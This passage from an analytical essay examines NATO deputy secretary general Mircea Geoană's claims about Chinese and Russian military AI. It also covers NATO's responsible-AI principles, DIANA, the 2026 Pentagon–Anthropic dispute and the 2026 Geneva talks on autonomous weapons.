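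Some of the private companies do important work. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech and another for a system to support decision-making. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, whose executives still benefited from it after iFlytek sold its shares. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA's missile force a complete combat drone, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Previously, only state-owned firms had supplied weapons of that kind. Some of these companies may be less independent of the state than the word "private" suggests. Tengden does not report state ownership, but a former senior engineer at a state aircraft institute founded it, and two regional governments invested heavily in it.

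These findings are compatible with the CNAS paper, which cited Chinese experts' estimate that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did any defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles. McFaul and colleagues instead counted the PLA's regular AI suppliers, 72% of which are nontraditional vendors. China has hundreds of thousands of high-tech companies, so 243 of them can be most of the PLA's AI suppliers and still a tiny part of the industry. The student's company may well have been typical in staying out of defence work, and the PLA can get a lot of civilian AI without it.

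The CSET study has serious limits. The notices exclude classified contracts, which probably include the most sensitive work. The notices with a published value total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. McFaul and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the fusion strategy caused the pattern they found. The PLA might have turned to young companies simply because they make a lot of AI.

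Kania was a leading sceptic about how far military-civil fusion had got, but in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023) she told a US congressional commission that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, comes closer to answering the student's question. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from the same two years and found it looking for AI in every domain of war, to combine data, improve sensors and help commanders make decisions. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA is also developing systems to identify the political views of foreign populations and manipulate how adversaries see events. Those systems would have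 been a much more direct answer than surveillance inside China. But requests for proposals are only evidence of what the PLA wants, and some of these systems may never work.

### Russia's hacking, disinformation and weapons

Geoană's examples of Russia's use of technology rarely involve AI. At the Hudson Institute in February 2020, he listed daily cyberattacks and election interference alongside the annexation of Crimea and attempted assassinations. When he turned to AI and facial recognition, he said much of it came from China.

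In the *Three Swords* article, Geoană wrote that China and Russia were "racing to develop" autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons and AI. He gave Xi's targets and dates for China, but for Russia he mentioned only a plan to build a lunar research station with China. He also mentioned two recent cyberattacks in the United States without blaming anyone. The American government has attributed one of them, the SolarWinds hack, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Skilled and patient hackers got into government agencies and companies without AI, by hiding malicious code in a routine software update.

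In June 2022, four months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Geoană told a Romanian innovation conference that Russia had invested heavily in hypersonic missiles, cyber capabilities and disinformation, according to NATO (2022). The missiles are the strongest evidence that Russia is a technological rival. Russia has fired the Kinzhal, which it describes as hypersonic, at Ukraine since March 2022, but Ukrainian forces shot one down with an American Patriot system in May 2023.

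The war in Ukraine made Russia look more dangerous but less technologically advanced. At the Hudson Institute in May 2022, Geoană called Russia a direct military threat, but said its first campaign had been "so poorly executed and so poorly planned". He still saw "high-end capabilities" in the Russian armed forces, but said they had not integrated cyber operations well. He thought they were too weak to attack NATO in the near or even medium term.

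Russia has since used AI on the battlefield. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can find and select targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese module containing a chip from the American company Nvidia. Russia has also used foreign AI for propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that two Russian influence operations had used its models to write comments and articles, though neither had attracted much of an audience.

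So Russia can do harm with AI that it could not have developed alone. Geoană's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that Russia was racing to *use* AI, and it would have fitted better with his view that NATO was in a race to adopt it.

### How China became "a threat"

Geoană's language about China hardened considerably while he was at NATO. In February 2020, he said that China's rise presented "challenges, not only opportunities", and called for the country to join arms control talks. In Chicago in June 2021, he said that nobody in NATO wanted to make an adversary of China.

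In May 2022, Geoană repeated that China was not an adversary and said that NATO did not treat it and Russia "in an identical way". But he was now also worried that China might help Russia in Ukraine. He said it would be "very severe" if China supported the Russian military or helped Moscow get around sanctions, but he felt it was still unclear whether China would do either.

By NATO's Washington summit in July 2024, Geoană had decided that China was a threat because it was part of a pattern of aggressiveness that was "basically fueling the war", as he told Murray and Paternoster (2024) in *'China is a threat to our security,' NATO deputy chief tells Euronews*. NATO leaders had just called China an "enabler" of the war in their communiqué, and Stoltenberg accused it of supplying Russia with tools and microelectronics. But Geoană said in the same interview, "We are not declaring China is our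 enemy. It is not."

Beijing replied that it gave Moscow no military assistance and that its trade was legitimate. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as military assistance. Microchips and machine tools are dual-use goods that factories can use to make washing machines or missiles, so China could be helping Russia build weapons without sending it any.

Geoană's strongest word about China, "threat", had little to do with AI. He used it because ordinary industrial goods were reaching Russia, which was at war on NATO's border, not because of Xi's goals for 2030 or private companies' software sales to the PLA. China's technological lead over Russia is part of what makes their partnership dangerous, since China can supply components that Russia can't make in sufficient quantity or quality.

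Pairing China with Russia is therefore inaccurate as a description of two countries competing for the lead in AI, but it describes their partnership and hostile activity online much better. Radmila Shekerinska, Geoană's successor, still names the two together when she talks about cyber and hybrid attacks, as in The Record's *NATO must impose costs on Russia, China over cyber and hybrid attacks*. Geoană's distinction between a threat and an enemy may also be weakening. At the time of the Ankara summit in July 2026, Europe was beginning to put China explicitly in the same category of threat as Russia, according to CHOICE's *The NATO Summit and the Long Shadow of Beijing*.

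## Keeping a technological edge while holding to democratic values

Geoană believed that NATO could keep up with its rivals without skipping tests or ignoring the law, even though such shortcuts can sometimes get a new weapon into service sooner. He explained this most fully in his 2022 GoTech World speech. According to NATO's transcript, he said that the alliance had to innovate "differently, responsibly, and cooperatively". "Differently" meant with less bureaucracy, and "cooperatively" meant with companies, universities and like-minded countries. "Responsibly" is harder to define, because he gave NATO's values three roles.

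Democratic values sometimes limit what NATO may do. "We cannot allow anything and everything to happen in this space," Geoană told HumanAIze in 2020, pointing to international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. He did not say which weapons or uses NATO would refuse.

More often he presented values as a source of trust. At GoTech World he said that NATO's rules were not meant to stifle innovation and would make innovators feel safe working with the military. He also had citizens' trust in mind. In a May 2021 conversation at Defence Disrupted, an event for defence start-ups, he said that many people, mainly the young, worried about autonomous weapons (transcript in NATO 2021).

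Values are also a way to compete. Geoană wanted NATO to set "the gold standard" for ethical use of AI around the world. At Defence Disrupted he said that the EU had the power of regulation but NATO had "the power of standardisation", and that even NATO's adversaries paid attention to its standards. This is more believable for ammunition than for AI ethics. Armies that fight together need shells that fit each other's guns, and manufacturers elsewhere want to sell to those armies, but a government loses nothing obvious by ignoring NATO's views on biased data.

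The case for rules based on trust and influence is that they benefit NATO. But a limit only matters when following it brings no benefit, so the test of Geoană's position is what NATO does when its values put it at a disadvantage.

### The AI strategy and the review board

NATO's defence ministers agreed its AI strategy on 21 October 2021, according to NATO. Four months earlier, Geoană had spoken of the strategy to the Chicago students as if it already existed, probably by mistake, since in May he had said NATO was still working on it.

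The full strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out, but NATO published a summary. Paganini (2021), in *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced the official wording of its six principles of responsible use. In plainer language, they are:

- **Lawfulness:** AI must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
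- **Responsibility and accountability:** people use judgement and care, and a human is clearly responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and review how a system works.
- **Reliability:** each system has a defined use, and its developers test it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governability:** operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
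- **Bias mitigation:** developers try to minimise unintended bias in systems and data.

The list closely resembles the five principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, with lawfulness added. NATO's leaders kept all six when they endorsed a revised strategy in July 2024. It calls for a network of facilities to test military AI, but also says that NATO needs to use generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable. The principles were still in force in November 2026.

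In October 2022 ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said the board was meant to make sure the principles were not just theoretical, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*.

The board's main product was to be a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check their AI projects. The board started work on the standard in February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO's timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of this work but not its completion. This may be an oversight, but NATO would probably have listed the standard if it were finished.

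The board has little power over national armed forces. Under its founding document, published by NATO, project leaders in NATO's own bodies assess themselves against the principles, and those bodies must comply with the certification standard once it exists. Member states, which own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, can choose whether to follow the board's advice.

### DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund

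DIANA, the accelerator that Geoană promoted at GoTech World, runs competitions in which start-ups propose dual-use solutions to military problems. Winners get grants, mentoring and access to test centres. In November 2023 it chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants for its first group. By March 2024, according to NATO, its network had 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centres in 28 countries. It was still running competitions in late 2026.

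DIANA can help a company make a good product but can't require anyone to buy it. Jorge Ricart (2023), in *NATO Defense Innovation and Deep Tech*, pointed out that contracts were up to the member states and remained difficult to arrange. NATO's leaders were still working on this in July 2026, when they endorsed a package at the Ankara summit to help new suppliers find buyers, finance and factory space.

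Twenty-four NATO members now take part in the €1 billion NATO Innovation Fund. The United States, Canada and France joined DIANA but stayed out of the fund, mainly to avoid duplicating their own programmes, according to Jorge Ricart. The fund is meant to last fifteen years, so it has about €67 million a year to invest, which is tiny compared with defence budgets. Geoană said it would signal promising areas to private investors rather than replace them.

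The NATO Innovation Fund is active and has adopted some of Geoană's language about values. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) makes safety and responsible development and deployment key considerations in choosing investments. This gives start-ups that want the fund's money a reason to think about responsible use early, which is roughly what Geoană had in mind, although the armies that later buy their products still decide how to use them.

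### Speed and restraint: a worked example

Suppose a NATO army has developed an AI targeting aid that searches drone video for military vehicles. An officer decides whether to attack what it finds. The aid did well in trials at home, but nobody has tested it where the army might have to fight, which would take six months. A rival has already fielded a similar system without testing it.

The reliability principle would rule out general use until the tests were finished. To follow the bias mitigation principle, engineers would check that the training data included local tractors and lorries. The officer would need enough time and information to reject a suggestion, a record of what the software had flagged, and a way to turn the software off. The law would also require the army to do everything feasible to verify that its targets were military.

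The tests matter because even a low error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the drones film 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The software finds 18 of these but also mistakes 5% of the 980 civilian vehicles for military ones. That produces 49 false alerts, so nearly three in four of the 67 alerts would be for civilian vehicles. If testing and retraining cut the error rate to 0.5%, there would be about five false alerts alongside the 18 correct ones.

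In peacetime, a six-month delay would do fairly little harm, though the rival would gain experience. In a war, guns that the software could have found would keep firing and kill soldiers. But the rival's haste would also lead it to waste ammunition and kill civilians, and its officers might stop believing the alerts. Much of what the principles require is ordinary good engineering, so speed and restraint conflict less often than one might expect.

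Geoană said at GoTech World that NATO wanted to adopt technology quickly "but also in line with our democratic values". Here, that suggests testing the software earlier, perhaps at a DIANA centre, and fielding it sooner for a narrower purpose, such as watching a stretch of front that civilians have left. The principles allow this because they tie reliability to a defined use. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which NATO's leaders endorsed in 2025, also leaves time for this by giving members up to 24 months to bring a new product into service.

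The harder case is a war in which the tests are unfinished but wider use would save soldiers now. Geoană never said whether finishing the tests or widening use should come first. The 2025 plan asks members to "accept risk", but that doesn't settle the question either, because the answer depends on who bears the risk. An army can reasonably accept more danger to its own troops from a faulty radio, but false alerts from a targeting aid mostly endanger civilians, who have not agreed to the risk.

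### Can voluntary principles survive competition?

One objection is that the principles are not binding, so members will drop them when a rival gets ahead. The objection is weakest for lawfulness, because the laws of war bind NATO's members anyway, but neglecting explainability does not break any treaty. According to Jorge Ricart, members also find it harder to act consistently because bodies such as the review board are voluntary.

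The board has instructions not to put "unnecessary barriers" in the way of adopting AI "at the speed of relevance". Officers working to a deadline will judge many barriers unnecessary. The six principles have remained in place since 2021, but this is only slightly reassuring, because principles this general could remain in place through almost any change in what armies do.

Geoană replied that clear rules create trust, and that trust speeds adoption. This is plausible. Officers will ignore a targeting aid they don't trust, and a company is more likely to invest in a product if it knows what tests the product must pass. If NATO's members all accepted the same certificate, a start-up could do the tests once and sell in 32 countries. That would save time, but it depends on detailed rules that members recognise, and a promise to use "appropriate" care isn't detailed enough. Geoană gave no evidence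 that the principles had sped anything up.

In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made his reply harder to defend. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

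In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

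The company doubted that its models were reliable enough for the job, while the Pentagon doubted that it could rely on a model with the company's limits built in. There is also a reasonable democratic argument that an elected government, not its supplier, should decide which lawful uses to allow.

The dispute is mixed evidence for Geoană's case. Anthropic's refusal supports his view that innovators care about how armies use their work. But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, so one company's distrust did not cut the military off from advanced AI. Geoană also expected limits to bring companies and armed forces together, but they drove them apart in this dispute.

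### Do ethics set NATO apart?

At Defence Disrupted, Geoană called democratic values and ethical norms "our number one strategic difference with our opponents". At both HumanAIze and GoTech World, he said that NATO's competitors "may not want to face up to" the ethics of new technology, whereas NATO did.

Anthropic, an American company, took its government to court over the military use of AI and won one of its two cases. That would be hard to imagine in China, given the party's power over companies under military-civil fusion. But this protection comes from the courts, and Anthropic would have had it even without NATO's AI principles.

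The UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, are a more direct test. They were held under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Seven countries, including NATO member Belgium, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The convention works by consensus, so any one country could block the proposal.

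Russia did most of the blocking at the UN talks on AI weapons. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft text still proposed at around 2 a.m. on the last night to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for binding rules, also blamed the United States for weakening earlier drafts. The countries gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

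The positions did not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the United States was reluctant to accept binding rules, and Britain, France, Germany and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Iran said they supported or would accept a new protocol.

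This is less damning than it looks. China has previously defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that hardly any real system would qualify, so its willingness may commit it to little. A country can also oppose a new treaty and still obey the laws of war, which some of the reluctant governments said were sufficient. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling deliberately, while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. So the United States and Russia behaved differently, but the difference was smaller than one would expect from Geoană's speeches. He also cited autonomous weapons as an example of what worried citizens, and NATO's members could not agree on whether to bind themselves.

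### Standards set alone or agreed with China

Geoană's idea of a gold standard was that NATO would write the rules and others would follow. He had sounded more open to shared rules in 2020, when he called at the Hudson Institute for codes of conduct and at HumanAIze for "international norms, rules and regulations." By 2022 he put much more stress on NATO leading, though he had not abandoned international cooperation.

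Geoană's boss, Jens Stoltenberg, went further than him in proposing engagement with China. In April 2023 he told a NATO arms control conference that the next step was to engage with Beijing on NATO's principles and "perhaps agree on some rules of the road for responsible use", The Japan Times reported.

With the targeting aid, a standard that only NATO follows leaves its army six months behind. If the rival had to test its system too, and did so, the delay would put NATO at little or no disadvantage. Shared rules therefore deal with the pressure to cut corners, which a NATO standard can't do unless rivals choose to copy it.

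An AI agreement would be difficult to verify because, as Geoană had acknowledged, algorithms are harder to check than warheads. A government could easily fake a record of software tests. A NATO standard at least doesn't depend on Beijing's honesty. But NATO can keep its own principles while it negotiates, and Stoltenberg's proposal treated those principles as a starting point.

Some of those conversations have since taken place without NATO. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Geneva talks two years later, according to Bot Mutiny, the United States said Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week, but it still would not commit to a binding treaty.
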